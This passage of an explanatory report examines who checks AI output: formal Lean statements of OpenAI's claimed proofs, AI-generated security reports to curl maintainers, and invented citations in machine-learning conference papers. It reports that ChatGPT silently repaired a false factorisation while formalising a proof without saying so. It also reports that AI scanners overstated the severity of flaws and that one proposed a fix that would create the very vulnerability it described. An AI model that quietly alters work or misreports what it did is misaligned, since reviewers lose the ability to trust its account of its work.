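That reader is hard to find. Every statement file loads Mathlib, but the files also contain 218 specially written definitions. When a statement uses a Mathlib definition, the reader can rely on the experts who have already checked it. When it uses a new one, the reader has to compare it with the standard meaning, including in odd cases that an outsider wouldn't think of. For example, the statement about a lattice cryptography problem has 40 new definitions, including its own version of NP, a standard class of computational problems. If that version is wrong, the proof might not show that the problem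 is hard in the usual sense. A programmer could read every line without noticing a slight difference from the standard definition, and an expert on computational complexity who didn't know Lean might not be able to read it at all.

The 223-line statement concerns Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is roughly that certain groups are determined by algebras built from them. The Lean theorem states that two groups are a counterexample. Within a day of publication, someone posted a critique claiming that OpenAI's groups failed a condition the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted it, and others found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. The critique seemed to be AI-generated, and the institution named on it appeared to exist only as a website. Some people in the discussion asked language models which side was right. After four weeks, no specialist who had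 read the statement had publicly given a verdict.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest that the dispute is about whether the lemmas used to establish the condition apply to the groups in question. This doesn't seem right if, as they also report, the formal statement contains the condition with its standard definition. The kernel would then have confirmed that the groups meet the condition, and an error in the group theory would have stopped the proof from compiling. An expert still has to check whether the statement's 22 special definitions together mean what Connes meant, but that is a smaller task than the dispute made it seem.

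Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with OpenAI's counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The day OpenAI announced it in May 2026, five mathematicians, who had presumably seen the argument beforehand, published a shorter version that they had verified themselves. Mathematicians accepted the result quickly because qualified people had checked it before it became public. For the August results, the release's records attribute the review to an AI agent. As Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge, this doesn't prove that no person read the statements.

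How much experts have to read also depends on what Mathlib contains. The Lean statement of the result about the zeta function takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so an expert has little to interpret. OpenAI's other statements would also need less expert reading if they used Mathlib's definitions wherever those exist.

If each of the 290 theorems with Lean code needed one afternoon from the right reader, the total would be a little more than half a working year for one person, which is not long for so many results. But according to DeMillo and Lipton, the release covers seventeen branches of mathematics, and no one person could read all the statements. The work would have to go to dozens of specialists who also know Lean, have their own research to do, and usually receive no pay or credit for this reading. Kallel and El Louadi propose making it a named role, with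 credit and, if possible, pay, and publishing who did it.

They also argue that a machine can never check whether a formal statement matches an informal question. To compare the two mechanically, someone must first write the question formally, and then it is unclear whether that version is faithful. At some point a reader has to judge that a formal text means what people intended. This argument rules out a proof that the two match, but an AI system that can read both could still make useful judgments, as human experts do without a proof. The reliability of those judgments is a practical question, and the missing two-dimensional condition shows that they can be wrong.

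### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A formal statement can be correct while the paper that comes with it contains mistakes. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to put the accompanying proof into Lean. That proof was false because it factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression is 1. ChatGPT corrected the factorisation to (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof, so Lean confirmed the claim even though the written proof was still wrong.

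They then examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof, which the company announced separately from the October release, shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. According to one lemma in the paper, bounding the first *m* derivatives of a certain function requires control over *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean code requires *m* + 5, which is a weaker result because it assumes more to reach the same conclusion. Elsewhere, the paper and the code give different bounds on the effect of pressure and reach them by different arguments.

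Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The Lean code proves only the five-derivative version of the lemma, which is weaker than the written one but enough for the final result. However, a mathematician who cited the four-derivative bound in new work might assume that Lean had verified it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen conclude that the prose still needs the same peer review as any other paper.

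They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve that problem in every case. The result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out AI review of a particular lemma, which can be easy to compare. When Bastounis and colleagues asked an AI model about the lemma on derivatives, it found the mismatch in 3 minutes and 24 seconds.

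Their prompt helped the model by naming the lemma and saying they were concerned about its translation. The review that missed the two-dimensional condition had a project of 417 files to check. Two cases can't establish how good AI reviewers are, but an AI reviewer is probably more useful to a person who already suspects a particular passage than to one who asks whether everything is in order.

### The objection that nobody will understand the proofs

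DeMillo and Lipton have a deeper objection, which would apply even if every statement were correct and Lean had no bugs. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem because mathematicians read the proof, criticise it, simplify it, teach it and use its ideas elsewhere, not because it has a formal derivation. This takes attention, which is limited, and AI has made arguments much easier to produce but no easier to understand. A company that releases proofs in bulk is therefore asking mathematicians to set aside their own research and act as its unpaid moderators. DeMillo and Lipton think a proof that no one can read "fails to function as a proof at all", because it conveys only that the theorem is verified.

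As a test, they propose that OpenAI choose one theorem and send someone to explain it and take questions at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts almost any reasonable abstract for a talk. This would show whether anyone at the company understood the result, though it probably wouldn't reveal a small error, such as a wrong sign deep in a long proof.

DeMillo and Lipton's argument about attention is strongest for the papers without complete Lean proofs. Their readers must look for errors as well as ideas, and may build on a result that OpenAI withdraws a day later. A Lean proof removes much of that work. Readers who only need the theorem can read its statement and skip the proof, and those who want the method can study it without checking it for mistakes.

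They also insist that mathematicians have no obligation to read any of the manuscripts. If so, most people can ignore most of them, and the burden is smaller than if all 722 had to be checked. But a doctoral student working on one of the 372 problems can't ignore a claim to have solved it. The student has to decide whether to continue, which may mean spending weeks checking an unsolicited paper.

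Other mathematicians share the concern about understanding but don't draw the same conclusion. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, collects public statements from several leading figures. Timothy Gowers stresses the insight that makes a correct solution intelligible, including the steps of discovery that finished proofs often leave out. Akshay Venkatesh stresses concepts, communication and how a field decides what matters. The survey chose its examples deliberately, so it doesn't measure how common these views are. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and refereeing, concludes that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that accepting a proof is a social process but wrong about where that process would lead.

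#### Mathematicians who check their own work with AI

The same tools can reduce the burden of checking when mathematicians use them on their own papers. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he uses AI to verify his papers in Lean and improve his research. He links to instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model. Buzzard, who published the post, said he probably would not have believed it in 2024.

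*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that does this with the author's help. For each theorem, it shows the Lean assumptions beside the matching phrases in the paper and marks any that the paper left unstated. The author can then confirm the meaning without reading the Lean proofs, which for one paper came to about 26,000 lines. The researchers tried the system on their own papers. In one on optimal transport, it proved all 12 results as printed. In another on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 and refuted two that could not be repaired without giving up the claim, though neither was a main result.

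The rates come from a handful of papers by the people who built the tool, so they may not apply elsewhere. But a busy referee could easily miss errors like the two refuted results. The method also avoids the shortage of experts that Kallel and El Louadi describe, because the author already knows what each theorem is supposed to mean. An AI-written paper has no such author, so someone else has to learn the subject well enough to fill that role.

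According to *From Solvers to Research*, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, uses AI to speed up routine work and checks its output independently. The mathematician Martin Hairer recommends trying to break an AI-assisted argument, tracing its sources, rewriting it in one's own words and disclosing AI's role when it materially affects the mathematics. Rewriting takes time, but it gives the author a reason to understand every step.

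Even Lean's supporters disagree about how fast to formalise mathematics. After the October release, some enthusiasts called for formalising all of it as quickly as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support the goal but warn that doing it badly would waste resources at best, and would more likely do lasting damage. For instance, a wrong definition in a shared library could change the meaning of every theorem that used it, and a kernel would not detect the error.

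#### Relying on a result that nobody understands

Terence Tao, a prominent mathematician who works with Lean, has suggested that traditional mathematics put too much weight on solving problems and too little on explaining and absorbing the solutions. DeMillo and Lipton report that he also warns that undigested machine solutions can "contaminate" a problem, because people who know the answer lose the incentive to look for a more illuminating route. A correct but poor proof published first could therefore keep mathematicians from finding a good one.

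For some purposes, mathematicians can safely rely on a certified theorem that nobody understands. If the theorem is true and its statement is right, whatever follows from it is also true. The result about the zeta function therefore turns many conditional theorems into unconditional ones, even if nobody understands its 199 pages. But without understanding the proof, mathematicians can't adapt its method to a different problem or see which assumptions they could relax.

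Not understanding the proof also makes a wrong statement harder to notice. Kallel and El Louadi point out that in the past, a person who read a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and so also checked that the theorem made sense. That incidental check doesn't happen when nobody reads a Lean proof. A mathematician who builds on an unread proof should at least read its formal statement and the definitions underneath, or identify someone who has.

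## AI-written reports of software flaws and the maintainers who check them

When someone reports a *vulnerability* (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) in a widely used program, its maintainers can't ignore the report as easily as mathematicians can ignore most unread proofs. Users may be at risk until someone has checked it.

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain it or its library, libcurl, and its developers estimate that there are about thirty billion installations. Its code is open source, so anyone can read it, look for flaws and report them. According to Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*, a security team of seven experienced maintainers assesses the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, has written about them on his blog throughout, and his posts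 show how the work changed as AI tools improved.

### When most reports were false

From 2019 the project paid for genuine reports through HackerOne, a website where researchers submit flaws and collect rewards. In the early years, a little over 15 per cent of reports described real vulnerabilities. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) put the figure for 2025 at about 5 per cent as of July. About a fifth of the reports were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for junk that people had produced with a language model. The other reports had also got worse, and he suspected that AI had misled some of their writers.

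curl was then receiving about two reports a week. Each one occupied three or four members of the team for between 30 minutes and three hours apiece, so a single report used between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. With one report in 20 proving genuine, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours on checking for every real flaw it found. Stenberg worked on curl full time and could absorb a wasted afternoon. Some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project, and one false report could use all of them.

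Stenberg suspected that the rewards encouraged people to submit whatever a chatbot gave them. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. By then, it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through the programme, and researchers had earned more than $100,000. The project also moved from HackerOne to GitHub, but GitHub offered no way to publish invalid reports or label them as slop, so it returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

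The drop in reports in February is weak evidence that money had been the problem. Stenberg acknowledged that the project had changed its website when it ended the rewards, so either change could have caused the drop. HackerOne had also compared curl with other open-source projects that paid rewards, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous year while curl's rose sharply, so the rewards can't fully explain curl's increase.

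### When the reports became accurate

The lull was short. In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that the share of real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16 per cent. Almost every report now showed signs of AI use. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

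By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, put this at four to five times the 2024 rate and double the 2025 rate. The approximate weekly figures below follow from those ratios.

| Period | Reports a week | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Real vulnerabilities this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 1.5 | about 15% | one a month |
| 2025 | about 3.5 | under 5% | one every six weeks, at most |
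| Spring 2026 | more than 7 | 15–16% | one a week |

The pace then increased. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, or nearly two a week.

Checking had become far more productive, since the team now needed six or seven reports to find a real flaw instead of twenty. But it had more work than ever. A false report costs nothing further once someone has rejected it, whereas a true one has to be repaired, tested and announced. If checking a report takes 5 hours, and dealing with a real vulnerability takes another 15, the team's weekly work is

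*hours* = *reports* × (5 + *share that are real* × 15)

At the 2025 rates that comes to about 20 hours. If 15 per cent of reports were real vulnerabilities and the number of reports stayed the same, the total would rise to 25 hours. If the number of reports also doubled, it would rise to 51. The 5 and the 15 are invented, and in this example most of the extra work comes from volume, but the improvement in accuracy adds work too. The formula leaves out ordinary bugs, which made up about 43 per cent of reports for much of 2026 and also need repairs, though less urgently.

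Stenberg usually works 50 hours a week on curl. In May he wrote that he was working more than ever, spent almost all his days on security reports, and might soon have to cut his hours.

#### Why the project cannot simply refuse

Readers often tell Stenberg to ignore reports made with AI. He is legally free to, since open-source projects typically offer no guarantees. But some of the maintainers sell support for curl and have promised their customers secure releases, and the project's reputation depends on fixing the flaws people find. Stenberg says ignoring the minor flaws wouldn't work either. Confirmed vulnerabilities receive a number in a public catalogue, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and if curl declines to number a real one, the reporter can appeal and another organisation will number it.

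The project refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. The catalogue's rules require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no emergency arose. The maintainers rested, reviewed neglected contributions and remembered why they enjoyed the work. Stenberg (2026) called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from it.

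On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, which under rare conditions could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The curl team confirmed it within hours. The timing was fortunate, because if the researcher had found the flaw in early July, they would have seen advice on the project's reporting page to come back in August.

### Checking one report

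The maintainers first try to reproduce the fault. AI has made this easier, because reports now often include a working demonstration that triggers the fault. Preparing one used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a flaw, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". A computer can run the demonstration and record what happens.

Maintainers then decide whether the fault matters for security, a judgement at which software is much less reliable. In May 2026 curl received the results of a scan by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was sharing only with selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, each of which the AI system had rechecked against the source code. After several hours' work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Three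 of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

To make this decision, a maintainer has to know what the program promises and how people use it. Many recent reports depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to choose, or on a fault so regular that any developer would notice it immediately. The faulty behaviour is real, but nobody can tell from the code that it will never hurt anyone. Maintainers also find it hard to tell vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. In April Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release and then withdrew it as "just a bug", according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*.

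If the fault is a vulnerability, the team rates it low, medium, high or critical, often by comparing it with recent cases. It rated the September flaw high instead of critical because an attack needed several unlikely conditions at once and would probably just crash the program.

AI tools often draft repairs for the flaws they report. On 5 November 2026, curl received 45 findings from OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic checks important open-source projects. The maintainers had asked to join. They judged five of the findings to be low-severity vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. A maintainer who applied the repair proposed in the last finding without checking it would have replaced correct code with a version that created the vulnerability described in the finding.

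Some of the other proposed fixes were almost exactly right. More often, a person had to work through a report that was far too long and then write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still pending when Stenberg described the batch later that month.

Finally, the team works out which versions contain the flaw, writes a public advisory, and releases a corrected version. AI can help draft the advisory, but people have to check that it describes the flaw correctly. Publication can also lead to new reports, because researchers now run each set of fixes through AI models to look for omissions and similar mistakes elsewhere.

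Even then, the corrected version protects users only when it reaches them. An American power company once asked Stenberg to update a copy of libcurl on its Windows computers. He couldn't, because another company's application had installed it and only that company could safely replace it.

### What the finder checks before sending a report

Whoever runs an AI scanner can check its findings before reporting them or leave the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of doing both. It pays six security firms to reproduce its models' findings, judge whether they are real, rate their severity, and write reports for the maintainers. It also sends some findings directly to maintainers without this independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

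The May 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), from a post on the Openwall mailing list (2026) that quotes the company's dashboard, and from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
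| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real, as a share of those reviewed | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without independent review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had repaired doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still unrepaired tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,450. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw.

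Expert review was also a bottleneck. By November the firms had examined about a sixth of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Anthropic attributes this gap at least partly to limited capacity. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that maintainers received had not gone through expert review.

#### How far to trust the 94 per cent

Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. The share of real flaws among all 37,966 findings may therefore differ from the 94 per cent among those reviewed. Echo, a software security company that Help Net Security cites, made the same point about the May figures.

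Anthropic also counts a finding as real if somebody has already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because the affected code is hard to reach or outside what the project tries to protect. The maintainers' standard can be much stricter. In curl's November batch, 41 of 45 findings (91 per cent) identified something worth fixing, but the team judged only five (11 per cent) to be vulnerabilities. The batch is small and curl is unusually well tested, so the gap may be narrower elsewhere.

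The security firm VulnCheck doubts an earlier version of the figure, 91.4 per cent, partly because Anthropic's public ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate findings than repaired ones. That comparison doesn't show that the findings were false, since a duplicate can describe a real flaw and repairs take time. But duplicates do waste maintainers' time. In November Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws after discovering that many duplicated its other findings, according to *About this dashboard* (2026). A finder is better placed than anyone else to catch duplicates among its own findings before reporting them.

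WaveSpeedAI, an AI vendor, cites an Anthropic review of 198 reports in which experts chose exactly the same severity rating as Mythos in 89 per cent of cases and came within one level in 98 per cent. A later, larger review found less agreement. Experts examined 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical, and judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical, so about three in ten of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. Because the later review included only findings with high ratings, where overestimates are concentrated, it gives maintainers a better idea of what to expect when a report is marked urgent.

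#### A finder who stays to help

Stenberg has "nothing but positive experiences" of working with Aisle, a company whose AI tools and engineers have found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group. People at Aisle back up the tools' findings, and its employees have contributed several dozen changes to curl's code. The maintainers still had to handle the vulnerabilities, but they had more help than a report alone provides.

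Spacing out reports can also help maintainers. OSS Scanner sent its 45 findings in one automated email, and Stenberg entered them in the project's public tracker over several days to soften the effect on his colleagues. The scanner's operator could have spaced them out itself, but delaying the report of a serious flaw would leave users exposed for longer.

### When news of a flaw gets out early

Finders and maintainers normally keep a serious flaw secret until a fix is ready. The September flaw in curl stayed private for 29 days. The team moved its next release up by two weeks but chose not to rush it out, because a hurried fix could have introduced new problems.

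Maintainers have less time to work carefully if news of a flaw gets out before the repair is ready. Suppose word leaks about a critical flaw in software that many websites use. Attackers with AI tools might find the flaw before the maintainers can finish and test a repair, and each site then has to install it. Until they install it, site operators can either leave their site open and risk an attack or limit access to it.

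Limiting access to the site is certain to keep some readers out, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain. If no attack happens, the site's owners may never learn whether the precaution worked or the danger was small.

The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* describes research from July 2026 showing that attackers had exploited 1.3 per cent of the vulnerabilities discovered by AI, the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. If maintainers could identify that small share in advance, they could safely leave most of the rest for later. Severity ratings are an attempt to identify it, so an exaggerated rating does more harm than a long-winded report.

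Keeping a flaw secret may also protect users less than it used to. Stenberg notes that curl now receives detailed reports of the same flaw from different people, and that if Anthropic had not sent its 45 findings, somebody else would probably have found them. An attacker with similar tools could find them too, so a maintainer who delays a repair can't assume that nobody else knows about the flaw.

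### Ways to reduce the load

In 2025, requiring a working demonstration with each report would have removed many false reports, because nobody can demonstrate a flaw that doesn't exist. The rule is still sensible because it saves maintainers time in reproducing the flaw. But AI tools now produce demonstrations easily, including for trivial flaws, so the rule does little to reduce the number of reports.

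Entry fees and reputation scores have a similar weakness. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who submit invalid reports, but a newcomer can open another account. People have repeatedly suggested that curl charge a fee and refund it for genuine reports. Stenberg objects that handling international payments is itself a burden and that a fee would deter some people who have found real flaws. A refundable fee would also do little about the present problem, because people whose reports were accurate would get their money back.

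Paid reviewers, such as the firms Anthropic uses, can reproduce faults and reject false reports. They are less able to decide what a particular project should treat as a vulnerability, so maintainers have to repeat part of the work. Paying for more maintainers would add capacity at every step. Companies that scan their own software already have staff for this. Customers using an Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to their fixing their own code instead of relying on volunteers. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts, which would pay for more developers, but no new customers signed up during the July pause, when only paying customers could count on help.

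The computer scientist Monperrus argues that people should not check AI's output, because human reviewers faced with an almost unlimited supply of it first cut corners and eventually approve everything. He wants AI to do the reviewing as well. curl already uses AI tools to review proposed changes, and they regularly catch mistakes that people missed. But when Mythos checked its own findings, the team still rejected four out of five. A separate AI reviewer might do better, particularly if it could compare findings with the project's past decisions, but someone would still need to tell it which risks the project is willing to accept.

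People who report a flaw and also supply a fix take on more of the work their report creates, but only if they have tested the fix and will correct it when the maintainers object. Otherwise, the fix is one more thing for the maintainers to check. The backwards finding in November also came with a recommended change.

curl's latest response has been to change what it accepts and who can help. The team has begun to raise the bar for a low-severity vulnerability, so that it can treat more far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. Since 26 October 2026 it has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, and keeps only high and critical ones private. Anyone can now challenge an assessment, propose a repair or help to write an advisory.

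The maintainers expect this to share the work among more people, not to reduce the work each report takes. The drawback is that attackers can read about minor flaws, sometimes weeks before a corrected release. Stenberg considers that unfortunate but unavoidable. He is less worried that someone will publish a serious flaw by mistake, because reporters rarely understate the severity of what they find.

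## Invented references and overloaded peer review

Scientific conferences, like open-source projects, depend on volunteers to check submissions. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where several *reviewers* from the same field read each paper and recommend accepting or rejecting it. In January 2026 a company reported that dozens of papers that had passed this review cited works that do not exist.

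### The references at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025. GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of them. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 invented references. Ansari (2026) points out in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* that the company's page gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place, but its table covers 53. The 53 papers are 1.1 per cent of those scanned, and at least three reviewers had assessed each of them.

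GPTZero's software searched the web and academic databases for each reference and flagged any it could not fully match. An employee then checked every flag by hand. The company counted references that had made-up authors or titles or blended several real works, but ignored misspellings, dead links and other mistakes a person might plausibly make. GPTZero sells this software, so it had a reason to find problems, but it published the references and anyone can look them up.

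Some of the invented references are crude, such as one that gives its author as "Firstname Lastname". Ansari classified 66 of the 100 references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Another four had a genuine identifier that belonged to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked the link would have found a real article and might have looked no further.

The NeurIPS board told Goldman (2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*) that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might have described a real paper to a language model and asked it to format the citation. Something like this seems to have happened at least once. After GPTZero published its list, one team said that a mistake had occurred in generating a reference in its paper, and supplied the details of a real article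 with the same lead author.

An invented reference shows that nobody looked up the cited source before publication. It is not direct evidence of whether the authors ran their experiments properly. The damage is greater when the paper's argument depends on the cited result, because the reader then has no evidence for that step.

An invented reference doesn't prove that AI wrote the surrounding text. Ansari traced one invented reference to an earlier paper and suggested that a language model had learned it there. But both papers are called NFL-BA and describe the same method, so a simpler explanation is that the authors carried it over from their own earlier version.

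### How conferences screened papers in 2026

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) started rejecting papers for invented references. In *Science at LLM Speed*, Meiklejohn (2026) was struck by how much work the organisers had to do to establish that a cited paper did not exist. At least three people reviewed every confirmed case.

ICLR (2026) describes the procedure in its retrospective on the 2026 conference. Software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several databases and on the web. Area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise the reviewing of a group of papers, examined the flagged references. The programme chairs, who run the selection, then checked them all again. ICLR *desk rejected* every paper with a confirmed case, which means it turned the paper down for breaking the rules, regardless of its reviews, though authors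 could appeal.

ICLR said that the system had "a significant false positive rate", but did not report how many papers it had flagged or how many of the flags were wrong. It desk rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for violations of all kinds, so at most 779 were rejected for invented references.

Translated titles caused some of the false alarms. For example, an author may cite a Japanese article by an English translation of its title. If the databases hold only the Japanese title, a search for the English one finds nothing, just as it would for an invented article. A person can still find the article through its authors, journal and page numbers, but first has to realise that the title is a translation.

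The penalty was harsher at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, because its organisers ran their check after accepting the papers. They found non-existent references in more than 100 of them and rejected those papers after senior organisers confirmed the findings. ACL acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. Its executive later decided that the authors had to resubmit through the normal process.

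Researchers disagree about whether that is fair. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, describes the options computer scientists were debating after the NeurIPS report, including retracting the papers and letting authors correct them. A fixed penalty punishes a garbled citation of a real article as severely as one that hides the lack of a source. But authors can check that their references exist far more easily than a conference can, and they would have little reason to check if they could correct errors after being caught.

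### Why reference checkers raise false alarms

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (July 2026) tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified the references by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong authors, wrong identifiers and works they could not trace.

| Checker | Problem references caught, out of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
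|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The sample is small, and HalRef is designed for papers in ACL format, which may explain its poor result. But every checker wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references.

Mistakes in extracting references from a document can also make real references look invented. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17 per cent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a question from a reader, İlter checked again and withdrew the claim in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026). The original software had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and a faulty search pattern joined identifiers to the text that followed them. İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files and found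 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14 per cent.

The first audit also missed real cases because it extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 invented references. Even in the better audit, the automatic stage classed only five of the 13 as missing or mismatched. It recorded the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Two had the correct identifier of the real work they distorted, so checking the identifier would have seemed to confirm them.

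When invented references are this rare, even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that CiteAudit, a newer tool that processes ten references in about two seconds, is 97.2 per cent accurate. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers with 50 references each, and 0.14 per cent of the million references are invented. If CiteAudit were equally accurate on real and invented references, it would catch about 1,360 of the 1,400 invented ones and wrongly flag about 28,000 real ones. At five minutes each, people would need more than 2,400 hours to check the flagged references.

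False alarms also make it hard to say how common the problem is. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used RefChecker to estimate that one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. GPTZero's figure for papers with at least one was 1.1 per cent, but this is probably too low, because the company said it had found hundreds of such references and published only 100. The higher estimate may include false alarms, although Russinovich and colleagues used a web search to recheck references that the databases could not resolve.

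The trend in fabricated references is more reliable than the rate for any one period, as long as the method stays the same. Badalova and Mayr summarise an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet*, which found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. A constant rate of false alarms could not produce this tenfold rise. The auditors did not establish how many of these references came from language models, and they also considered deliberate manipulation and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, as possible causes.

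### Who reviews papers, and how much they check

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions also rose at FAccT, a smaller conference on fairness and accountability in computing, which received 985 in 2026, 21 per cent more than the year before (FAccT, 2026).

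For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. If each paper had 50 references, a reviewer who spent two minutes on each reference would need nearly seven hours to confirm that the cited works existed. In a survey of 97 researchers for *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7 per cent of the reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references. GPTZero found invented references in ICLR submissions that reviewers had rated 8 out of 10 on average.

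For its 2027 conference, ICLR considers people qualified to review if they have had at least one paper accepted at any of about two dozen conferences and journals. An accepted paper shows that they have taken part in successful research in or near the field, but a co-author of one robotics paper may know little about the theory of language models. The main text of a submission can be up to nine pages long, and its appendices can be any length. Reviewers don't have to read the appendices or examine the code, which may contain errors in proofs or experiments.

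ICLR recruits most of its reviewers by making authors review. Each submission must have at least one qualified author who agrees to review three papers, and anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six. Authors who don't finish their reviews can have their own papers rejected.

The minimum does not produce enough reviews by itself. At ICLR 2026, about 20 per cent of submissions had no author among the reviewers. Suppose 100 papers need four reviews each, and 80 of them each supply a different person who reviews three papers. The conference would then have 240 of the 400 reviews it needed, and would have to get the rest from people willing to review more than three.

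ICLR has responded by limiting each author to 20 papers for 2027, only one of which can lack an author qualified to review. In 2026 it desk rejected about a quarter of the papers without a qualified author, and accepted those that reached full review at about half the usual rate. (These proportions must be approximate, because if 20 per cent of the 19,525 papers had no qualified author, a quarter of those would be 976, more than the 779 desk rejections ICLR reported in total.) The organisers admit that the one-paper limit will hold back some newcomers with several good papers, and that it lets qualified reviewers offer their names in return for authorship they haven't earned.

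Compulsory reviewing also gives people a reason to use an AI system to write their reviews. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, desk rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2 per cent of its submissions, because authors who were required to review broke its rules on using AI in reviews (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The penalty removes some careless reviewers, but the conference must then replace them.

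### What authors gain when reviewers cannot check

According to You and colleagues, heavy verification pressure changes what authors do as well as what reviewers notice. Their model measures how closely a conference's scores follow the real scientific value of papers, a correlation they call *truth-coupling*. If reviewers properly verify a share *v* of the papers and judge the rest by surface signals, then

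*truth-coupling* = 1/√(1 + (1 − *v*)² × *r*)

Here *r* is the variance of the errors in those surface judgements divided by the variance in the papers' real value. If reviewers verify a quarter of papers and *r* is 1, truth-coupling is 0.8. As a field matures and improvements become smaller, papers differ less in real value and *r* grows. When *r* is 4, truth-coupling falls to 0.55, even with the same reviewers working equally hard.

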